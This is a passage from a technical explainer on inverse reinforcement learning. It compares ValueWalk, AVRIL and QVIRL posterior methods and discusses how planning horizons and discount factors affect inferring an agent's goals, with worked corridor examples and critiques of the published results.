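Any table of Q-values implies exactly one reward function. In the corridor, suppose the proposed Q-values are 0.81 for stepping right from cell 4 and 0.9 for the best action in cell 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the step must be 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. If the proposed value for the step were 1.0 instead, the reward would be 0.19.

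ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids calling a planner by sampling tables of Q-values. At each step, it proposes a table and computes the rewards that its Q-values imply. It then accepts or rejects the proposal based on the likelihood of the demonstrations under those Q-values multiplied by the prior probability of the rewards. The accepted rewards are samples from the posterior.

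The change of variables requires a correction, because the prior describes rewards while the walk moves through Q-values:

$$p_Q(Q)=p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$$

P̄ holds the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next when the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a single state and a single action, R = (1 − γ)Q, so for γ = 0.9 a range of 10 in Q corresponds to a range of 1 in R, and the determinant is 0.1. The determinant changes only when the best action changes in some state, so the program can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to the samples. The method also needs as many Q-values as rewards. If the reward depends on the state alone, the sampler has to walk through state values instead, one per state.

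ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo because the calculation is short and, with a softened maximum, differentiable. This sampler uses the gradient of the posterior to make long jumps to values that are still probable. Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Because successive samples in a random walk are similar, the researchers measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give.

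| Cells in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Better jumps account for a factor of about 13 of the speedup, and working with Q-values accounts for another factor of 24.

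In the 9-cell grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk. The expert walks to a goal cell that ends the episode and has a true reward of 10. The posterior for that cell's reward still includes mildly negative values, because an agent would also head for the goal if staying in the grid were worse. In the samples where the goal's reward is negative, other cells' rewards are negative too, a dependence that separate error bars for each cell would not show.

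When states are continuous, ValueWalk cannot sample a table of Q-values, so it samples the weights of a network that computes them, then calculates the rewards at chosen points. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, each run took between 2 and 19 hours. AVRIL, an older method, took one to five minutes.

### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AVRIL, short for approximate variational reward imitation learning. They had hospital records in mind, since nobody can try out half-learned policies on patients. Instead of drawing samples, AVRIL fits an approximate posterior q by variational inference. A network takes in a state, with or without an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The standard objective to maximise would be

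$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid R)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior. But evaluating the first term still means drawing rewards from q and solving a planning problem to get the Q-values for each one. Training would also have to pass gradients through the planner.

AVRIL replaces all those solutions with one second network, Q_θ, and trains the two networks together on

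$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\Big[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The first term alone would be behavioural cloning, with the network's outputs interpreted as Q-values. The last term is a soft version of the Bellman equation. It subtracts the discounted value of the recorded next action from the value of the current action to get the implied reward, and encourages that reward to be probable under q. λ sets how strongly the two networks must agree.

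Chan and van der Schaar report that AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive-care data at least as accurately as the alternatives. The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below average. This makes medical sense, but there is no true reward to compare it with.

A posterior over rewards should come with a posterior over Q-values, but AVRIL has only one Q-function. Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect". A simple case shows how it affects the uncertainty. Suppose the prior for a reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Q-network implies a reward of exactly 0 for some action. Setting the derivatives of the last two terms to zero gives q a variance of 1 − λ, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.1 and falls to zero when λ reaches 1. The number of times the expert took the action doesn't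 matter, because each repetition adds the same two terms. In this case, the width of the posterior depends on λ, which the programmer chooses, and not on the amount of evidence.

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a 3-by-3 grid with a very wide prior, using a version of AVRIL that they had given knowledge of the environment. With λ at 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where accurate sampling gave values between 40 and 64. At 0.5 it was almost zero in eight cells, and at 0.1 the posterior was practically the prior. The value of λ at which the variance collapses depends, however, on how many terms each state adds to the sum. In their 2025 work on choosing which demonstrations to ask for, they tried AVRIL, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

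### QVIRL

QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL) is the 2026 method whose Atari scores appeared earlier. Like ValueWalk, it computes rewards from Q-functions instead of Q-functions from rewards, but it uses variational inference for speed. It learns a probability distribution over Q-functions, rather than a single Q-function as AVRIL does, and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

An encoder network takes in a state and an action and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the Q-value, along with an embedding e, which in the experiments is a list of four numbers. The covariance between any two Q-values is

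$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a),Q(s',a')\big)=\sigma(s,a)\,\sigma(s',a')\,k\big(e(s,a),e(s',a')\big)$$

The kernel k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The Q-values therefore form a Gaussian process whose kernel acts on embeddings that the network learns.

Demonstrations say nothing about the general level of the Q-values in a state, because adding 10 to all of them leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. The Bellman equation also ties each Q-value to those that follow. An observer can therefore be very unsure about two neighbouring Q-values and quite sure about the difference between them, and the reward is a difference. Writing V for the value of the next state, and assuming that state is known, the variance of the reward is

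$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_Q^2-2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V)+\gamma^2\sigma_V^2$$

Suppose two Q-values each have a variance of 1, and γ is 0.9. If they are uncorrelated, the first minus γ times the second has a variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and a standard deviation of about 1.35. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance is 1.81 − 1.71 = 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. A model without covariances could reach 0.32 only by cutting the standard deviation of both Q-values to about 0.24, which would greatly understate their uncertainty.

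In the corridor, suppose the observer knows the goal is on the right but not how large the prize p is. Stepping right from cell 4 has a value of 0.81p, and the best action in cell 5 has a value of 0.9p. Both values are uncertain, but the reward for the step is 0.81p − 0.9 × 0.9p = 0 for any p. If p has a standard deviation of 1, ignoring the correlation between the two values would give this reward a standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 0.

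The value of the next state is the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly Gaussian variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu_1\Phi(\nu)+\mu_2\Phi(-\nu)+\omega\,\varphi(\nu),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega}$$

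Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the variables, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The variance has a similar formula. Clark's method treats the maximum of the first two actions' Q-values as a Gaussian with this mean and variance, then takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third action's Q-value, and so on through the remaining actions. QVIRL computes covariances by treating the final maximum as a weighted mixture of the actions' Q-values, with more weight on actions that are more likely to be the best.

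For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives a maximum with mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a cruder shortcut, which uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would put the value of the next state at 0 and make the reward too high by 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.51. If the two means are 3 apart, the shortcut is off by less than 0.01, so it fails mainly where the observer doesn't know which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues found that it worked well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point for new implementations.

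The probability of the expert's action should be an average of the Boltzmann formula over all the Q-values the model considers possible. This average has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation by Lu and colleagues from 2021:

$$p(a\mid s)\approx\left[\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta\,(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_a-Q_{a'})}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

The square root shrinks differences the model is unsure about. Suppose two actions have mean Q-values 1 apart, and β is 2. If the Q-values were known exactly, the better action would have probability 0.88. With unit variances, its probability is 0.75 if the Q-values are uncorrelated and 0.87 if their correlation is 0.95. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of 10,000 draws and judged it reasonably good, though less accurate at low correlations.

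Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log p(a\mid s;\theta)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_R\,\|\,p_R\big)$$

The first term measures how well the Q-values predict the expert's actions. The second compares the implied distribution over rewards, q_R, with the prior p_R. In a small grid, this comparison covers every state and action, so it also constrains rewards in cells the expert never entered. In continuous environments, it covers batches of the expert's transitions and, where available, transitions from other sources such as the learner's own practice runs. In that case, QVIRL still needs a hand-set weight on the second term.

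Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except for the Atari games. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor and Space Invaders about seven hours.

### Checking the posterior

A policy can perform well even if it is based on a poor posterior, so Bajgar and colleagues also checked the posterior itself. They used the 100 random 8-by-8 grids described earlier, with five demonstrations of at most five steps in each, and drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as a reference. They chose AVRIL's λ by comparing its results with the reference on ten other grids, which gave AVRIL some advantage.

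| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, which is serious overconfidence. QVIRL's contained it 90 per cent of the time, as they should, but intervals taken from the prior alone would have done the same. The grids' rewards were drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and the methods used that same Gaussian as their prior. The prior's average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43, because 25 demonstrated steps give little information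 about most of a grid's 64 cells.

QVIRL's closeness to ValueWalk and the performance of its policy are better evidence that it learned something. On the earlier scale from 0 (random) to 100 (best possible), the policy based on QVIRL's mean reward earned 70.8 under the true reward, against 75.4 for ValueWalk's and −22.2 for AVRIL's. However, the last row of the table shows that QVIRL's predictions of the expert's actions differed from the reference by about 21 percentage points of probability in an average state, not much better than AVRIL's 25.

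QVIRL makes other approximations besides Clark's formula and the one for the likelihood. It assumes that Q-values and rewards are Gaussian, but in the 3-by-3 grid many of the accurately sampled reward posteriors were visibly skewed, and QVIRL matched their means and variances only roughly. In continuous environments it also replaces the average over possible next states with the one that occurred. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action with a true reward of 0 leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The action's Q-value is 0.45, but the reward computed from a single transition is −0.45 if the next state is worth 1 and +0.45 if it is worth 0. Such errors tend to cancel over many transitions and disappear when the environment is deterministic.

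QVIRL's loss also differs from that of ordinary variational inference. It takes the logarithm of the average likelihood at each recorded step, rather than the average of the log-likelihood. With β = 1, a known difference of 1.10 between two Q-values gives the better action a probability of 75 per cent, and so does an uncertain difference with mean 1.25 and variance 1. The likelihood part of the loss is therefore the same for both, however many times the same choice is recorded. The prior term decides how wide the distribution stays, whereas a true posterior would keep narrowing as records accumulated. The check on the grids would be unlikely to reveal this, because the expert's records there were so short.

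The checks also cover only small grids with known transition probabilities and a known β. Bajgar and colleagues had no accurate reference posterior for the spacecraft, the driving simulator or the Atari games, so the only evidence there is that QVIRL acts well and assigns high probability to the expert's held-out actions.

### A reward that is itself random

All these methods treat the reward for each state and action as a fixed but unknown number, so the spread of the posterior measures the observer's ignorance. This is different from randomness in the reward itself. Suppose one feeder gives a mouse 0 or 2 pellets with equal probability on every visit, while a second always gives the same number, which the observer thinks is equally likely to be 0 or 2. In both cases the number of pellets has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With enough evidence, the observer would learn the second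 feeder's amount but still couldn't predict what the first would give on each visit.

Under the Boltzmann model, an agent's choices carry no information about the first kind of variation. The model's Q-values are expected rewards, so the agent is indifferent between one pellet for certain and an even chance of two or none. When the true reward is random, QVIRL therefore estimates its expected value.

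In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) try to recover the variation too. Their method assigns each state and action a distribution of rewards. It searches for rewards under which the expert's total returns are at least as good as the learner's at every point in the range, from the worst outcomes to the best. The learner usually maximises its average return in the worst 5 per cent of cases, so it dislikes risk.

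In Wu and colleagues' 5-by-5 grid, one goal gives a reliable reward and the other a random one with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals and the high variance of the second, which a Bayesian baseline based on averages missed. But the inference depends on the agent's assumed attitude to risk. An agent indifferent to risk would make the same choices if the second goal gave a lower average reward, and Wu and colleagues accept that demonstrations alone do not identify the true reward.

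Wu and colleagues also analysed 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared the inferred rewards with recorded dopamine levels. The average inferred reward had a correlation of around 0.3 with the average dopamine level, and its distribution resembled the dopamine signal's more closely than the Bayesian baseline's did. Part of that resemblance came from their choice of a skewed family of distributions, which they made because earlier research had found dopamine signals to be skewed. Their method also uses a single distribution to represent both variation in the reward and the observer's uncertainty about it, so a wide distribution for a rarely seen action could mean either that the reward is erratic or that the observer has too little data.

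## Why are goals far in the future harder to infer?

In the corridor example, the goal was three moves away, and the observer learned something useful from each step. A goal a hundred moves away has much less influence on the agent's first steps. The observer has to infer the goal from many pieces of weak evidence, and small mistakes in the model can outweigh that evidence.

### The evidence in one step

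Suppose an agent stands d cells from a reward of 1 in a long corridor. If it steps towards the reward, it arrives on its dth move, and the choice is worth γ^(d−1). If it steps away, it arrives two moves later, and the choice is worth γ^(d+1). The difference between the two Q-values is

$$\gamma^{d-1}-\gamma^{d+1}=\gamma^{d-1}(1-\gamma^2)$$

In the earlier example, d was 3 and γ was 0.9, so the difference was 0.154. With d = 100 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.0074. If β is 5, the Boltzmann model gives the right step a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−5 × 0.0074)), or about 0.509. A walker who chooses between the two directions at random takes the same step with probability 0.5.

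The evidence from many such steps does add up. If the agent walks straight to the reward, the 100 steps together are about 22 times as probable under the goal as under aimless walking. An observer who began with even odds would end up assigning the goal a probability of 0.96. The table gives the same calculation for three discount factors, with β = 5 throughout.

| Discount factor | Probability of the first step | Odds for the goal after 50 steps | Odds after all 100 steps |
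|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50001 | 1.02 to 1 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.509 | 3.2 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.502 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

An impatient agent, with γ = 0.9, reveals almost nothing about its goal until it is close to the reward, so the observer learns the goal at about the time the agent reaches it. A very patient agent, with γ = 0.999, reveals little even at the end, because a wasted move reduces its expected return so little that the Boltzmann model predicts it will wander. Under that model, a straight walk is only slightly more probable than it would be by chance.

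A longer corridor doesn't make the goal much easier to infer either. Over a walk of D steps, the differences between the Q-values add up to (1 + γ)(1 − γ^D), which is always less than 2. Each step adds at most β/2 times its difference to the logarithm of the odds, so the total can't exceed β. With β = 5, the odds for the goal over aimless walking stay below e⁵, or about 148 to 1, however far the agent walks straight.

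This limit depends on the size of the reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 10 instead of 1, the same 100 steps favour the goal by more than 200 billion to 1. Distant goals are therefore hard to infer when a wrong step reduces the agent's expected return only slightly compared with the noise in its choices, but a sufficiently valuable goal can be inferred even when it is far away.

### Large values and small rewards

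A long horizon also makes small errors in the Q-values matter more. At any distance, the Q-values of the two actions differ by a fraction 1 − γ² of the larger one, which is 19 per cent at γ = 0.9, 2 per cent at 0.99 and 0.2 per cent at 0.999. If a neural network underestimates the better action's Q-value by 1 per cent and overestimates the worse one's by 1 per cent, the difference almost disappears at 0.99, and at 0.999 the worse action gets the higher estimate.

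The same problem affects the subtraction that ValueWalk and QVIRL use to get rewards from Q-values. Suppose an agent's true reward is 1 at every step forever. Its Q-value is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If the network's estimates of the current and next Q-values have independent errors of about 1 per cent, the error in the inferred reward is about 0.13 at γ = 0.9, 1.4 at 0.99 and 14 at 0.999.

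Errors that the two estimates share affect the reward much less. If every value is too high by 1, the reward at γ = 0.99 is too high by only 0.01. The correlations between Q-values, which QVIRL models, therefore matter more as the horizon grows.

Small errors in a reward can also build up into large errors in value. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 moves away is worth 0.37. If the observer's estimate wrongly assigns a reward of 0.006 to each step spent near the start, 100 such steps have a discounted value of 0.38, so a planner using that estimate would stay near the start.

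### Snapshots and dull days

So far the observer has had a record of the whole walk, but Steinhardt and Evans, in a post in the Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, argue that records of people will rarely be that complete. Internet services hold many short snapshots of different people but few detailed records of one person over years. Econometricians call a record of the same people over time panel data, and a series of samples of different people repeated cross-sections. They have long known that it is hard to learn about individuals from repeated cross-sections.

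Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with election polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, two people who behave differently today may have different plans, or may be at different stages of the same plan.

The corridor example shows roughly how much evidence this loses. If the 100-step walk at γ = 0.99 is cut into ten recordings of ten steps, the first recording favours the goal over aimless walking by 1.2 to 1 and the last by 1.6 to 1. If all ten come from one person, or from people known to share a goal, the odds multiply to 22 to 1. If each comes from a different person whose goal must be inferred separately, the odds never exceed 1.6 to 1 for any of them, unless a recognisable subgoal falls within the recording.

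Even long records of one person can have systematic gaps. An online service may record a student reading course notes every day, but it is less likely to record the exam or the internship the grade led to. The data then mostly cover the student's effort and leave out the reason for it.

The second argument applies even when the record of the person's behaviour is complete. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors about how the person pursues that goal would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner that only tries to predict actions would then choose the model with the wrong motive.

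Scoring the models by probability gives much the same result. Suppose the model based on enjoyment assigns a probability of 0.99 to each dull day and 0.01 to the change on day 100. To match its score, a rival model with the correct goal must assign the person's actions an average probability of about 0.946 a day, so it would score lower at 0.94.

In the corridor, an observer could wrongly explain a straight walk by supposing that the agent has no goal and gets a reward of 0.92 every time it steps right. With β = 5, such an agent would take each right step with probability 0.99, and 100 in a row with probability 0.37. With a distant reward of 1 instead, the straight walk has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, because under the Boltzmann model the agent would slip often. The walk is therefore about 10²⁸ times more probable under the wrong explanation. If the distant reward were 100, the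 walk would have a probability of 0.57, and the two explanations would fit about equally well. The conclusion depends on whether the observer's prior allows one reward to be a hundred times larger than the others.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Someone studying for an exam concentrates on the topics that will come up, while someone who merely liked reading would not. A model that includes the goal could predict such details and earn a better score. They call the objection reasonable, but reply that researchers have been wrong about similar predictions before. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated language as a sequence in which each word depends on the few before it. The tree structure mattered too rarely to improve the average score.

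The reply is now dated, because neural language models predict text far better than those short-range models, partly by picking up long-distance dependencies, although nobody gives them the trees. Modelling deeper structure can evidently improve prediction when a model is flexible enough and has enough data. An IRL observer with a few demonstrations has less flexibility and less data, so the warning still applies there. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. In their example, that would mean giving day 100 more weight than the other 99 days.

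### Choosing a shorter horizon on purpose

An observer might do better by ignoring distant rewards, since they are so hard to handle. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies what happens when the learner uses a smaller discount factor than the expert's true one, γ₀. The learner uses this effective discount factor, γ̂, both to infer a reward and to plan with it. The study then measures how much value the resulting policy loses under the true reward and γ₀.

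Their theorem puts an upper limit on this loss in the worst starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, N the number of recorded state-action pairs and |S| the number of states. |Π_γ̂| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one allowed reward when the discount factor is γ̂. The first term represents the error in the reward due to limited data, and rises with γ̂. The second represents the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches the true discount factor, γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore be lower than γ₀.

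Xu and colleagues explain the first term as overfitting. With a long horizon, more policies can be optimal for some reward function, so a small sample is more likely to fit a wrong one. They prove that this set of policies never shrinks as γ̂ rises. In their construction, it contains one policy at γ̂ = 0 and at least (|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) × |S| policies when γ̂ is close to 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. For 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹. But the set shrinks to one policy at γ̂ = 0 only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every allowed reward function. If the observer doesn't know which action that is, a reward function can reward whatever action a policy takes. Every policy is then optimal for some reward function even at γ̂ = 0, so shortening the horizon doesn't rule out any policies.

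The bound is also very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 times R_max. At γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 0.09/(0.01 × 0.1), or 90 times R_max, and more data can't reduce it. Suppose there are 100 states, δ is 0.05 and, generously, the set contains only one policy at every horizon. When N is about 6,000, or 60 observations per state, the bound is smallest at γ̂ = 0.9, where it guarantees only that the loss is at most 95 times R_max.

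The proof also has a gap. The theorem's first term shrinks as N grows, but the appendix derives one that grows in proportion to √N. The proof also counts an error only when the learner attributes to the expert an action the expert never takes. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so accurate records contain no such actions, and the error is zero from the start. The calculation omits the learner's errors in states it has never seen, which is where overfitting would do harm. The theorem is best treated as motivation for the experiments, which are more convincing.

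Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task, with ten random environments of each. Two were grids, one of 100 cells with 4 goals and one of 225 cells with 6. The other two were versions of Objectworld with 100 cells, one with a linear reward and the other with a nonlinear one. They adapted Ng and Russell's linear programme and the linear maximum-entropy method to use different horizons, and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. The true discount factor was 0.99 for the linear programme, and the true horizon was 20 steps for the maximum-entropy method.

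In all four tasks and with every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. With little data, errors fell as γ̂ rose to a middle value, then climbed steeply as γ̂ rose further. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, lower with a moderate amount, and higher again with more. Xu and colleagues explain that a learner that has seen only a few states must extrapolate, so it gains more from long-range planning than it loses through overfitting. Their bound doesn't predict the high γ̂ for very scarce data, because the best γ̂ under the bound only rises with more data.

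The learner can also find a good horizon without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues held back a fifth of the data, tried 20 random discount factors, and kept the one whose policy made the fewest errors on the held-back part. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using the true discount factor, 0.99. They tried only values below 0.99, so the search couldn't have chosen a longer horizon than the true one. The grids were 10 or 15 cells wide and had several goals, so the nearest goal was usually only a few moves away. The experiments therefore support a shorter horizon for tasks where little of importance is far away.

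### When a distant goal becomes a liking

A learner with a short horizon can copy an agent with a distant goal, but only by changing the reward. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) explains how, using a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that. With a horizon of one step, the planner considers only the reward in the next cell. It can still travel the whole corridor if the reward in each cell equals that cell's value to an agent heading for the true reward. At γ = 0.99, that value is 0.37 for a cell 100 moves away, 0.61 at 50 moves and 1 next to the goal. The learned reward is then a copy of the value function. It describes an agent that slightly prefers each cell to the one before, and no longer shows that the agent was heading for a single distant goal.

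MacGlashan and Littman used a learner with a six-step horizon in a 30-by-30 grid, where the true reward was 1 for reaching a blue cell, −10 for cells of three other colours and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward rose smoothly towards the blue cell and looked more like the true value function than the true reward. After giving the learner four demonstrations, they tested it from two new starting points and with the blue cell in a new place.

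| Steps of lookahead | Obstacles hit from new start 1 | From new start 2 | With the goal moved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 s |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 s |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Even one step of lookahead was enough to reach the goal, including after it had moved. The short-horizon learners' features included their distance from the nearest cell of each colour, so they could learn a reward for being close to blue, wherever blue was. If they had learned rewards for particular positions instead, they would have gone to the goal's old position.

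As a result, the model that best predicts an agent's actions may not be the one that best explains them. The method of Xu and colleagues picks the horizon that best predicts held-back actions from the same environment. But a reward shaped like the value function predicts the same actions there as the true goal does, so this test can't be used to distinguish them, and with little data it tends to favour the shorter horizon. The two explanations can make different predictions when the environment changes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a short cut to the goal opens up for the person with 99 dull days, a model that attributes the work to enjoyment will predict that the person carries on with it.

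An observer who only wants to predict the agent's next action in familiar conditions can reasonably use the shorter horizon. An observer who wants to know the goal should treat that horizon as a setting of the learning algorithm, not as a finding about how far ahead the agent looks. They also need to keep explanations with long horizons in the posterior until they see how the agent acts in a changed situation, such as when a route is blocked or a new short cut opens.

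### Inferring the horizon as well

The alternative is to treat the agent's discount factor as another unknown, but then either patience or a larger reward can explain the same choice. Suppose an agent passes up a reward 2 moves away for a larger one 10 moves away. If its discount factor is 0.99, the far reward only has to be 1.08 times as large as the near one. At 0.9 it has to be 2.3 times as large, and at 0.5, 256 times.

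A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that guaranteeing a correct reward requires the exact discount factor, but it assumed that a small error would have only a small effect. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, even with unlimited data.

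The proof relies on changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour. For any choice of a number Φ(s) for each state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so an agent with discount factor γ acts as before. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't use behaviour to tell these rewards apart. But if the agent's true discount factor is 0.989, the incomplete cancellation leaves an extra reward of 0.001 × Φ(s′) for entering s′. If Φ is 10,000 in some state, the extra reward is 10, far more than a goal worth 1.

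This is a worst case that requires enormous values of Φ. A prior that makes huge rewards improbable would exclude many of these values, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward remains in the set. They contrast this with getting β wrong, which is harmless when the whole policy is known because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

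Observing several agents can separate patience from reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Each extra expert adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor, so fewer combinations of reward function and discount factors fit all the experts.

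They tested this in three small environments, assuming complete knowledge of each expert's policy. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with some reward. About 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks, with errors above 0.5 on their measure. With three experts, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found a compatible reward only at the true values in all three environments.

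The practical algorithms were less exact. One of them, based on linear programming, estimated the three discount factors in the simplest environment as about 0, 0.35 and 1. It ranked the experts correctly by patience, but the values were wrong. The reward it learned still transferred well to similar tasks, with an average error of 0.009. The other algorithm, based on maximum entropy, had an average error of 0.21 on those tasks. Both did well in the remaining two environments. All of this depends on the experts having exactly the same reward. If one doctor seems more far-sighted only because she cares more about avoiding a second intubation, the method will wrongly attribute her behaviour to a higher discount factor.

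A single discount factor may also be the wrong way to describe a person. The procrastinator that Steinhardt and Evans simulate in the same post doesn't discount at a constant rate, and people may look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer how far ahead people plan at each moment. They trained several planners on one shared reward, and each planner counted the rewards that followed an action over a different number of steps. Another network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each state. They applied the method to 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a game about overtaking on a motorway.

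On held-out episodes, the model's most probable action matched the player's 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing game and 71.8 per cent in the overtaking game. A standard method with an unlimited horizon matched 54.9 and 62.9 per cent of actions, and a version of the model with the same fixed depth for every player matched 61.0 and 65.4 per cent. Limiting the depth therefore accounts for more than half of the gain over the standard method in the first game and under a third in the second. Behavioural cloning predicted actions best, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

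The inferred rewards differed less between the new method and the standard one than the predictions did. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The planning depths are harder to interpret. Each planner also uses a learned estimate of the value beyond its window, so a depth of ten steps doesn't mean the player ignored everything later. In the overtaking game, the change in a player's depth near another car did not reproduce well across training runs. The longest depth in that game was 24 steps, which is 4.8 seconds of driving.

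## How can one explanation cover a long sequence with stages and changes of aim?

So far the agent in the corridor has walked in one direction. Now suppose its goal lies behind a locked door in cell 7 and the key is in cell 1. Starting from cell 4, the agent takes nine moves to walk left, pick up the key and walk right to the door. It leaves cells 2, 3 and 4 twice each, going left the first time and right the second.

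An observer who records only the agent's cell can't explain this walk well with any reward. A reward for each cell leads to a single policy, which goes left in cell 3 with the same probability p on both visits. The two opposite moves then have a joint probability of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For the three cells together, the limit is 1/64. If the state also includes whether the agent has the key, there are 14 states instead of seven, and one reward for opening the door explains both halves of the walk.

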